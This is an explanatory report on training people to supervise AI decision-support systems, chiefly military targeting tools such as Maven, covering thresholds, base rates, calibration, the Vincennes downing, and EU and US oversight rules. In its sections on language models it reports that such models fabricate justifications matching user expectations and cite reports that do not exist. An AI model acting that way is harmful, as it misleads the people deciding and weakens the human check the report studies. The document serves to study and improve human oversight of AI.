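# Training analysts to supervise AI decision-support systems

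## What the analyst does and how a decision made with AI advice goes wrong

An AI decision-support system uses artificial intelligence to sort data or recommend a decision, which a person then accepts, changes or rejects. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes decision support systems as computerized tools whose analyses, recommendations and predictions inform human decisions. Hospitals use them to mark suspicious areas on scans, public agencies to pick out cases for inspection, and armed forces to find targets. Organisations count on the person who reviews the output, called the analyst or operator, to catch bad recommendations, and they train analysts to do it.

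A prominent military example is Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US Defense Department. It puts intelligence from many sources on one map and is used to manage each target from first detection to strike. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official told a conference the system had over 100,000 users in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January. At the same conference, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran, an average of about one every four minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US forces in that war, had promised in March that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in a report on these systems by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). The value of such a decision depends on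 what happens to each item before it reaches the person deciding.

### One detection, from camera to commander

Take an invented analyst in an army headquarters, whose job is to find truck-mounted rocket launchers in a valley of farms. A drone photographs the valley several times a day and produces more pictures than one person can look at. (The real volumes are far worse. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank.)

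A detection model goes through the pictures first. A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules a programmer wrote. Its makers collect thousands of pictures in which people have marked the launchers and run them through the program. After each batch, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the many numbers inside the program so that its output moves closer to the human markings. When the output is close enough, the makers freeze the numbers. Nobody gives the program a definition of a launcher, so its output depends on whatever patterns in those pictures helped to reproduce the markings.

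For one afternoon's picture, the model outputs a box around a vehicle beside a shed, the label "rocket launcher" and the number 0.83. The number is a confidence score, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, for how strongly the boxed area fits what the model learned to associate with the label. It can be read as a probability only if somebody has checked it against results and found that about 83 in 100 past launcher detections with scores near 0.83 were launchers.

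The system then applies a threshold, the score below which it shows nothing. The threshold here is 0.5, so the detection passes and the box appears on the analyst's screen as an alert.

The analyst then checks whether the long parallel tubes on the truck are launch tubes or, since this is a farm, irrigation pipe. The analyst enlarges the picture, compares it with last week's picture of the same yard, looks for intercepted radio traffic that would put a military unit nearby, and reads the record for the site. The analyst can confirm the label, change it, reject it, or ask for another drone pass. If the analyst confirms it, the item goes to an officer with the authority to order a strike. The officer sees "rocket launcher, confirmed", a position on the map and a list of weapons in range, but not the 0.83 score or the possibility that the tubes are irrigation pipe.

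Real systems follow much the same path. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina in which a program picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite pictures, soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. In today's Maven, according to CSIS, a detection appears in a yellow box. The user selects it, compares nearby aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the strike from the same screen. With this software, a cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell that used more than 2,000. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up targeting without loss of rigour, but its figures are all about speed, and it gives none for how often analysts caught a wrong label.

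The confirming step also has a subtler problem. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". In the hypothetical case, the system picked that truck out of all the vehicles in the valley and labeled it "rocket launcher" before the analyst looked at it.

### What the threshold settles in advance

A false alarm is an alert when no launcher is present, and a miss is a launcher that triggers no alert. Raising the alert threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 launchers appear on camera in a month.

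| Threshold | Alerts shown | Launchers among them | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 150 | 90 | 60 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 70 | 10 | 30 |

Both rows use the same model. Unless its scores separate launchers from pipe trucks perfectly, no threshold eliminates both errors, so whoever sets the threshold is choosing which error the unit will more readily accept. That person is often not the analyst. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* reports that NATO members apply different confidence thresholds and operational rules, and may therefore interpret the same data differently. An analyst who does not know the threshold cannot judge how to interpret an empty screen, which is much weaker evidence of an empty valley at 0.8 than at 0.5.

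### When the advice is a paragraph

Maven and similar systems now contain language models. Developers train these models on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train them further to respond to requests. CSIS reports that such models can take in thousands of detections, look for patterns over time and help analysts develop courses of action. It cites an anonymous official who credits them with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

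A language model gives the analyst more to check than a detection model does. A detection model makes one narrow claim about one part of a picture, and the analyst can check it against the picture. A language model might write that a launcher unit is using the farm, that it will probably move within the hour, and that a strike now is the best option. The picture bears on only part of the first claim. The second is a forecast of what people will do, and CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* points out that accurate models and directly observed data are lacking for this kind of prediction. The same report warns that language models can present false information confidently, fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept a bad recommendation. If the text includes a confidence level, the analyst also has to find out where it came from, because it may be a detector's score or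 more generated text.

### Four outcomes, and the silent case

Once a piece of advice is on the screen, it is right or wrong, and the analyst follows it or rejects it.

| | The analyst follows it | The analyst rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** (a launcher) | The launcher goes forward to the officer | The launcher stays where it is and may fire |
| **The advice is wrong** (a truck with pipe) | A farmer's truck goes forward as a target | The analyst has caught the error |

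Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers call the two ways of failing at this automation bias and algorithm aversion. In automation bias, a person uses the advice in place of checking. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* notes that users have repeatedly failed to recognise or correct AI errors. In algorithm aversion, a person rejects advice that is right or more reliable than the alternative.

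An analyst's check is worth having only if it separates launchers from farm trucks carrying pipe better than the model's score does. The number of alerts rejected doesn't measure this. Of the 150 alerts at the 0.5 threshold, 90 are launchers and 60 are trucks. An analyst who confirms every alert sends all 60 trucks forward and adds nothing. A more cautious analyst rejects 50 of the trucks but also 20 of the launchers, so 70 launchers and 10 trucks go forward. Raising the threshold to 0.8 gives the same result without an analyst. To do better, the analyst must either read the picture better than the model does or have information the model lacked, such as last week's photograph or the knowledge that farmers are laying pipe this month.

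The table has no cell for the ten launchers that produced no alert, because the analyst had no advice to follow or reject. An analyst who judged every alert correctly would still miss all ten. Analysts can find them only by searching the pictures that the system left unmarked, which is the work the system was bought to save. These errors are also hard to learn from because, unlike rejected alerts, they leave no entry that someone can review later.

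### What happened on the Vincennes

Failing to use correct information, the error in the top right cell, can be as deadly as the error in the cell below and to its left. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 during a gun battle with Iranian small boats. The Airbus, with some 290 people on board, was climbing out of Bandar Abbas, a shared military and civilian airfield.

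Aegis, the ship's radar and combat system, could not tell one type of aircraft from another. The official inquiry, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), does not support the claim that Aegis identified an airliner and the crew overruled it. Aegis did track the aircraft accurately. The aircraft was climbing steadily, and its transponder was sending only a Mode III code, which airliners use but military aircraft can also send.

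The first mistake came from a separate indicator, on which an identification supervisor saw a military code, Mode II, and announced an F-14 fighter. The indicator did not follow moving aircraft automatically. It stayed pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, and it may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge it. Seconds before the decision to fire, another crew member began to report that the aircraft was descending, although his console showed it climbing. The senior air-warfare officer had access to the same figures but passed the report to the captain without looking at them. He later testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable.

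The inquiry concluded that a captain who had used the system's data alone "might not have engaged". Its reviewers disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. General George Crist, then head of US Central Command, thought that the last of these reports "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have determined the captain's decision, because an unidentified aircraft was closing on the ship and ignoring its warnings, and the captain had very little time.

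The Vincennes is good evidence that people can die when a crew doesn't read correct machine data. It is weaker evidence about distrust, because the inquiry describes men who believed their colleagues rather than doubted Aegis. The crew also relied too much on one instrument and too little on another within the same seven minutes, so telling them to trust the equipment more, or less, would have corrected one error and made the other worse.

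### What an analyst would have to be good at

Training should therefore teach at least five competences rather than a general attitude to machines. First, analysts have to know the system in detail, including things like its threshold or an indicator that does not follow its target. Second, they have to spot mislearning, which happens when a model learns a pattern that fits its training data but is not the one its users need. For all the analyst knows, the valley model might be responding to tyre tracks around parked trucks. Third, they have to check the inputs, because a sound model will give bad advice about an old picture or an outdated site record. Fourth, they have to calibrate their reliance on the advice to how likely it is to be right in each case. Fifth, they have to remember that they are responsible for their own decisions, because confirming a label can easily feel like less than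 a decision when the software suggested it and an officer will give the order.

It is much less certain that training can instil all this firmly enough to make a person a dependable check. The Vincennes case gives reason for doubt. The Department of Defense inquiry found the crew adequately trained, and Crist wrote that the air-warfare officer had erred "despite all of his training". The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* reported that the crew had trained on Aegis for a year, including in simulated combat, but had never felt the pressure of battle. The crew may have practised the wrong things. The ship missed two exercises meant for the Gulf because it was deployed in a hurry, and the investigating officer, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, recommended that missile drills include drones flying like airliners. But Fogarty also asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the main display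 and making the indicator follow its target, changes that would help a badly trained crew as much as a well-trained one.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), takes that second argument much further. It calls brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to attack "upstream design problems, not operator problems", and argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. CSET puts more emphasis on operators, calling for thorough training and for examinations for those involved in lethal operations.

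ARI is surely right that no course can give the valley analyst time that the schedule does not allow, or last week's photograph if the software does not store it. But time and photographs do not help an analyst who does not know what to look for. A study would support training if it showed that trained analysts, working at the real pace, tell good alerts from bad ones better than untrained analysts do, and separate them better than changing the threshold would.

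## What the rules require a competent operator to know

The European Union's AI Act, a US Defense Department directive on autonomous weapons, and a declaration on military AI by nearly 60 governments all call for trained operators. A United Nations expert group has drafted a passage on automation bias. None of these texts defines a competent operator. The AI Act comes closest by listing what a person overseeing a system should be able to do, but it doesn't apply to armies.

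### Literacy, oversight and competence in the AI Act

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or puts its name on it, from the deployer, which uses the system in its work. A company that makes software for reading scans is a provider, and the hospital that buys it is a deployer. (Confusingly, "operator" in the Act means organisations like these, not the person at the screen.)

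Article 4 of the AI Act requires organisations to address AI literacy and covers AI systems of every kind. The Act's opening chapter, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Organisations originally had to aim for a "sufficient" level of literacy among their staff. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that wording. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account what their staff already know and where they will use the system. They need not guarantee "any specific level" of literacy in any individual, so a firm that runs a reasonable course has complied even if an employee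 learns nothing from it. The legislators reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

Article 14 is much more useful to a course designer. It applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, as the European Commission publishes it, the provider must supply such a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

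- understand its capacities and limitations, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

If the Act covered the invented valley analyst, the items on limitations and interpretation would translate directly into lessons on which farm vehicles the model confuses with launchers, what a score of 0.83 means and where the threshold is. The item on automation bias is much weaker because it requires only awareness, and an analyst can define automation bias perfectly and still confirm all 150 alerts. The item on overriding lets the analyst reject an alert but doesn't cover how to tell which alerts to reject. The list doesn't include checking the inputs. Article 26 makes the deploying organisation responsible for ensuring that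 input data are relevant and representative, so far as it controls the data.

At least two competent people must separately verify a remote biometric identification, such as a face match from a street camera, before a deployer acts on it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum uses where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names. They argue that the awareness duty is hard to enforce and falls on the wrong party, or at least on too few. They trace the bias partly to design and the context of use, which a rule aimed at providers does not adequately address. This seems right, because even if the provider prints a warning in the manual, the deployer decides how many alerts an analyst must clear in an hour.

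Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Because competence and training are listed separately, a certificate of attendance should not be enough to show competence. Authority is also required, and an analyst who needs an officer's permission to reject an alert has little of it. The article does not define competence. *Recital 91*, an explanatory note to the Act reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, describes it as, in particular, "an adequate level of AI literacy, training and authority", but Article 4 no longer guarantees any level of literacy. The two duties remain separate, though, because the new sentence in Article 4 limits only the Article 4 obligation, and the Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

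The Omnibus did postpone them. In December 2026, Article 4 is the only one of the three that applies.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 4 | 2 February 2025 (present wording: 27 July 2026) |
| Articles 14 and 26, for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

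Systems already on the market on those dates come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private clinic could therefore keep using a scan reader first sold in 2027 for years without having to assign a competent overseer under Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

The Act does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the operator is a soldier or a contractor. If a police force bought the valley detector to look for stolen lorries, the Act could apply to that use because it would not be exclusively military, but the army's use would still be excluded.

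### What the military texts add

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy says that states should train personnel who "use or approve the use of" military AI so that they "sufficiently understand" its capabilities and limitations (quoted in Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*). This training is meant to help them make judgments that fit the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias. In one respect the declaration goes further than the AI Act, because it covers people who approve the use of AI as well as those who use it. In the valley, the officer who sees only "rocket launcher, confirmed" would need training along with the analyst. But the declaration is a political commitment with no legal force, it says only that states "should" provide the training, and each government decides what "sufficiently"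 means.

The UN text is a provisional draft from May 2025 by the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It calls for measures that find automation bias and correct or reduce it as far as possible, a provision Kahn and colleagues also quote. The draft is not binding, and it does not require a training course, since a redesigned screen or a slower schedule would satisfy the wording equally well.

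The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* is binding, but only on the department's own organisations. It makes the military services responsible for training on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Operators and commanders are to understand how a system's autonomy functions, what it can do and where its limits are, in realistic operational conditions. The requirement for realistic conditions is valuable, as the Vincennes crew's training suggests. The directive leaves the services to decide what each course covers and what level an operator must reach.

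The directive's text is also subject to change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and requires a review every year after that. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) described the directive as core Pentagon policy since January 2023, when it was last fully revised, and asked what would protect troops and allies if a hasty update cut testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. On 24 July, the online law and policy journal Just Security still described the update as pending. Anyone building a course on the 2023 text has to check whether a newer one has replaced it, and check again each year.

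For analysts, the directive's scope is a bigger problem than its date. It governs weapon systems, and software that recommends a target to a person does not fire anything. CSIS argues that the software-driven chain from detection to strike should itself count as a weapon system, and notes that this would require a new definition. Until the definition changes, the valley analyst probably falls outside the directive's training clause, even though a strike may depend on that analyst's click. So as of December 2026, no binding text clearly requires an army to train this analyst to any particular level.

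### The Pentagon's six groups of learners

The Defense Department's 2020 AI Education Strategy sorts its people into six groups by what they do with AI: lead it, drive it, create it, facilitate it, embed it or employ it. The valley analyst is in the last group, the end users. The department's training combines open online courses, live small-group sessions, virtual classrooms and a final project on the job.

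Sorting people by their work is sensible because an engineer who builds a detector and an analyst who reads its alerts need different training. But the end-user group is still very broad, since it includes both analysts who confirm targets and clerks who summarise emails, and their jobs have little in common.

The strategy has lasted longer than the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which led the Pentagon's AI work when the strategy was published. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the changes in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of 14 October 2026. The department closed the center in 2022 and gave its role to a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which is responsible for guidance and for services such as training. In August 2025 that office stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary of defense and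 moved under the under secretary for research and engineering.

A plan organised by role also depends on knowing who holds which role. In an earlier report, GAO recommended that the department finish defining and identifying its AI workforce. The department promised new guidance in August 2024, but the recommendation was still open in September 2025, with no further update from the department.

The October 2026 report also covers the staff who are meant to put the Pentagon's "responsible AI" principles into practice. A 2023 memo authorised ten positions, including an AI ethicist. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that only three were filled as of February 2026. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing the same audit, adds that the office was unlikely to fill the vacancies during its restructuring. By April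 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials blamed on other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing.

The military services run most of the courses, so seven vacancies in a policy office don't show that analysts lack training. Two answers to GAO's survey are more relevant to what analysts can learn. According to Bot Mutiny, a Marine Corps respondent said the responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, where much intelligence work takes place. An Air Force respondent said companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. An instructor cannot teach a model's limitations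 if its maker has not disclosed them. GAO asked ten organisations about one AI use each and does not generalise from the answers, so they show that these obstacles exist but not how common they are.

### Whether the rules need a pass mark

None of these rules sets a score that an operator has to reach, so employers may focus on recording attendance, which is the easiest thing to prove. The law firm Sidley reproduces an answer from the European Commission's guidance on the original Article 4, which said that employers had no obligation to measure what employees know. Inside Privacy, a law blog, reports that employers also needed no certificates and could rely on internal training records. Suppose that one hospital shows its staff an hour of slides, while another drills them on scans that the software misread and bars anyone who fails from using the system. Both hospitals can produce the same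 attendance record, although the first spends far less.

The think tank interface finds no published evidence that any AI literacy programme, public or private, does what Article 4 requires. It calls for the depth of knowledge to depend on a worker's role and tasks, and for some way to measure that knowledge.

The Commission declined to set strict requirements because sufficient literacy depends on context, and organisations with high-risk systems may need additional measures (Data Protection Report, 2025). Much of this reasoning is sound. A pass mark for telling launch tubes from irrigation pipe is useless to a radiologist, and an update to the detector could make it useless to the analyst too. A national exam for every user of AI would have to test what all the systems have in common, which is mostly vocabulary. People would pass it by learning definitions, and the certificate might hide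 an analyst's lack of preparation.

But this is an argument against a single standard for everybody, and the objection does not depend on one. A rule could require each deployer to set a pass mark for its own system, test staff on cases with known answers (such as outputs with planted mistakes) and keep the results. The regulator would not have to write the tests. Article 26 already requires "necessary" competence, and a regulator could reasonably ask how a deployer knows that its staff have it.

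An organisation that sets its own pass mark can set it low, especially when it is short of analysts, so someone outside the unit would have to see both the test and the scores. A regulator could do this for a hospital, but a classified targeting system would need an inspector with the clearance to look at the cases and the authority to stop analysts who fail the test from using the system.

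## How much of the algorithm an analyst needs to understand

The AI Act calls for overseers who understand a system's capacities and limitations. A course could try to meet that standard with three days on neural networks, or with an afternoon on the farm vehicles that the detector confuses with launchers. One way to choose what to teach is to ask whether knowing each fact would change how an analyst treats any alert.

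Knowing how a system was trained and tested helps an analyst judge its output. If the makers of the valley detector trained it on pictures of desert, an alert beside a greenhouse deserves a closer look. If they never tested it at dusk, an empty screen at dusk is little evidence that no launchers are there. Knowing how the program uses its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, doesn't help in this way. The program multiplies pixel values by the weights and adds up the results whether the picture shows a launcher or a pipe truck, so being able to explain the arithmetic gives an analyst no reason to doubt one alert more than another.

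How much someone needs to understand depends on whether they build the system or use it. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) argues that a data scientist needs to see a model's real decision criteria because they can expose a systematic error. For end users, how the model works is secondary to information that lets them check its decision. A direct test would be to teach one group of analysts how a network computes its output and another what its makers tested it on, then count the errors each group catches. No such experiment appears to exist, so the case for leaving the network's weights out of the course rests on this argument and on the time it would take to teach them.

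A little of the mechanism is worth teaching. Many classifiers divide a total score of 1 among a fixed set of labels. If those labels are "launcher", "tank" and "lorry", a combine harvester can only be scored on those three, and "launcher" may receive 0.9 only because the other two fit even worse. This takes a minute to teach and changes how an analyst reads a high score.

Some of the rest should be in the model card, a short document that developers publish with a model. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) treats intended uses, out-of-scope uses and limitations as essential information for users, but also finds that the cards never discuss trade-offs between competing design goals. The valley analyst would probably have to ask whoever set the threshold why it is 0.5.

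### The same detector in two valleys

Three quantities describe how a detector performs in a particular place. Analysts usually search a large image in small squares called tiles, so the formulas here use tile counts.

- Base rate = tiles that contain a target ÷ all tiles
- Recall = targets the model flags ÷ all targets
- Precision = correct alerts ÷ all alerts

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 tiles contain a launcher, a base rate of 1%. The model flags 90 of them, so its recall is 90%. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 tiles, which adds 495 false alarms. The analyst sees 585 alerts, of which only 90, or about 15%, are right. If the same model were used in a valley where 20% of the tiles contain a launcher, and its recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, about 82% of its alerts would be right.

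| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles with a launcher | 100 | 2,000 |
| Launchers flagged | 90 | 1,800 |
| False alarms | 495 | 400 |
| Precision | 15% | 82% |
| Tiles the model classified correctly | 95% | 94% |
| Launchers among unflagged tiles | 10 in 9,415 | 200 in 7,800 |

In general, if b is the base rate, r the recall and f the share of empty tiles that the model wrongly flags:

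precision = (r × b) ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

An analyst who learned to trust the system in the second valley will be badly misled in the first, where about five alerts in six are wrong. Overall accuracy is almost the same in both valleys, so the analyst can't use it to detect the problem. A model that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate in the first valley. About one unflagged tile in 940 contains a launcher in the first valley, compared with one in 39 in the second, so the analyst most needs to search unflagged tiles in the second valley, even though its alerts are more reliable. These figures assume that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same after the move, but a new landscape may well change those too.

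A real competition produced worse figures than the invented valley. Barrett's oesophagus is a condition of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer, so doctors regularly check patients for early abnormal growths. In *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) tested models from 11 teams on more than 25,000 images, measuring precision at the threshold where each model found 90% of the growths. With one growth for every 100 healthy images, precision was below 4% for every team, and the best model reached 3.5%, or about one correct alert in 29. On the full test set, where about 12% of images showed a growth, the same model reached 32%. Both results are consistent with a model that wrongly flags roughly a quarter of healthy images, so the rarity of the growths is enough to explain the difference. In another team's own validation,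 its model was 97.25% accurate but missed about a third of the growths.

Rarity also affects human performance. Jaspers and colleagues cite visual search research in which people disproportionately overlook rare targets, so an analyst in the first valley may be less reliable at checking the system's output, as well as busier.

People are also bad at the arithmetic. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) cite a well-known example in which a mammogram finds 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women. If 1% of the women have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it, yet physicians often mistake the test's recall, 80%, for this figure. Psychologists have proposed using counts instead of percentages to reduce such errors, and "90 of 585 alerts" is probably easier to teach than the formula.

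The same researchers tested how a skewed model affects people who already know that a condition is rare. They asked 46 adults in Britain to diagnose invented patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The participants first read that colds are the most common human disease and that dengue is very rare in Europe. Each participant then diagnosed 60 patients with each of two models, answering once before seeing the model's advice and once after. One model had learned from equal numbers of cases of each disease, and the other mostly from dengue cases. The researchers chose the patients so that each model diagnosed 30 correctly and 30 incorrectly.

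When participants started with a wrong answer and the model was right, they switched to its answer 55% of the time on average with the balanced model, but only 12% of the time with the dengue-heavy model. When they started with a correct answer and the model was wrong, they kept their answer 58% of the time with the balanced model and 75% with the dengue-heavy one. They seem to have noticed a problem with the dengue-heavy model and largely disregarded its advice, even when it was right. But the advice still influenced them. Seeing it doubled the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold, and even their answers before seeing the advice gradually shifted toward dengue during the session.

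This study was small, its participants were lay people, and their adviser was wrong half the time, which is more often than an army would knowingly accept. The balanced set also contained the three diseases in equal numbers, so anyone who took dengue's rarity into account would have done worse on it. This makes the study weak evidence about base-rate neglect itself. The drift towards dengue is more useful to a course designer, because it happened even though participants had read that the disease was rare. Nobody had told them what data the model learned from, and it is still unknown whether that would have helped.

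### Why 0.9 need not mean 90%

Like the 0.83 on the valley analyst's screen, a score works as a probability only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often it is right. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, warns that they often don't. Written as a formula, calibration means that for every score p:

P(the label is right, given a score of p) = p

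A well-calibrated model isn't necessarily useful. One that gave every tile in the first valley a score of 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated but would find nothing.

Base rates are one reason why a score can mislead. Developers often train on sets with an artificially high share of the rare object because they have few examples of it. Suppose half of the training pictures contained a launcher, and a score of 0.9 in that mix meant nine launchers for every false alarm. The first valley has 99 empty tiles for every launcher, so the odds fall from 9:1 to 9:99. An alert that still shows 0.9 on the screen then has a 9 ÷ 108, or about 8%, chance of being right.

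*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of changing base rates on 30 medical image tasks. As the base rate moved away from its development level, the scores became less reliable and the thresholds that developers had tuned were no longer suitable. A correction that used only an estimate of the new base rate, with no new labelled images, cut the error rate by a quarter on average. The correction assumes that the target looks the same in development and in use. It also needs someone to estimate the new base rate, which an intelligence staff is better placed to do than the software's maker.

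Training can distort scores in either direction, even when the base rate is right. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that older image models tended to be overconfident, while three newer ones were underconfident on familiar kinds of picture. Adjusting the scores after training worked well on familiar pictures, but on badly degraded ones it left one of the newer models worse calibrated than before.

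Poor conditions can also leave a model confidently wrong. The calculation behind a score usually doesn't separately check whether the model has seen anything like the picture before. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures that they degraded step by step. Under the heaviest simulated cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%. A rule for setting aside low-confidence pictures didn't help, because the models stayed so confident that it set aside almost none. The team also reviewed 152 papers presenting models for such imagery and found that none included a calibration measure.

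Hekler and colleagues found a milder effect in their newer models, which were underconfident to begin with, and this partly offset the overconfidence caused by degraded images. The satellite results are more relevant to an analyst reading drone images, although Lehmann and colleagues simulated the cloud and did not test vehicle detectors. No standard discount works for every score, so the analyst needs results for the model in use, from the same area and season.

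Calibration also decides whether a threshold makes sense. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) treats the threshold as something that follows from the relative cost of false alarms and misses. For calibrated scores the rule is short:

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

A commander who thinks a missed launcher is nine times as bad as a false alarm should want alerts for scores of 0.1 and above, while one who thinks the reverse should want them only from 0.9. If the scores are poorly calibrated, the commander gets a different trade-off between missed launchers and false alarms from the one intended, and nobody at the screen can tell.

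*Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) notes that object detectors give no probability that a region is unoccupied, so an analyst looking at an empty screen has no number to recalibrate. Analysts should also expect detectors to miss objects when conditions change. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a road-scene detector that researchers trained on one collection of images and tested on another, where most of its errors were missed objects. A sudden drop in detections after the weather changes may therefore reflect missed objects more than reduced activity in the valley.

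### When the model writes prose

A language model often shows no confidence score. If it does, the score may be the probability of the next word, which is not the probability that a claim is true. *CALIBER* (2026) warns that confidence estimates that are reliable on the kind of task used in training may be unreliable on others.

A language model writes its errors as fluently as its correct answers. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell et al., 2024) adds that the justifications it invents tend to match what the user expects rather than how the model reached its answer. If the model writes that a launcher unit is at the farm because vehicles arrived at night, the analyst should treat the night arrivals as one more claim to check. There may be nothing to check that claim against if the model gives no source. The analyst also has to open any source it does give, because the model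 can cite a report that does not exist or does not support the claim.

Answers can also vary with the wording of the question. An analyst can ask the system whether the farm is a launcher site, and then ask separately what goes on there. If the answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, because the system can make the same mistake both times.

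Forecasts need rewording before anyone can check them. Probasco and colleagues contrast "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that unrest followed in 90% of the cases where certain indicators appeared. The second version lets an analyst ask how many cases there were, which matters because nine out of ten is much weaker evidence than 900 out of 1,000.

### Whether seeing the probabilities helps

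Experiments only partly support showing analysts every probability the system has. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with science and engineering students. In the first, 27 students solved visual puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. When they then saw an explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy did not improve.

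The second experiment split 100 students into five groups and gave each person ten puzzles. Students without the AI got 24.6% right. The other groups had an AI that was right on six of the ten, and they scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. No group given extra information did significantly better than the group given only the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, students who saw its probabilities found the right answer 37.5% of the time, against 16.2% for those who read explanations from a language model. With 20 people in each group, this difference was not statistically significant.

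The third experiment used written logic questions and 80 other students, again with an AI that was right six times in ten.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed it when right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

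On the written questions, students who saw the language model's explanations did best. They were the only group to beat the 60% that the AI would have scored alone, but even they left more than half of its errors uncorrected. One likely reason for their lead is that a student can check a written argument against a written question, step by step. The probabilities were a poor guide because the language model often gave very high ones to wrong answers. The experiments used different AI models for the puzzles and the questions, so they can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the model.

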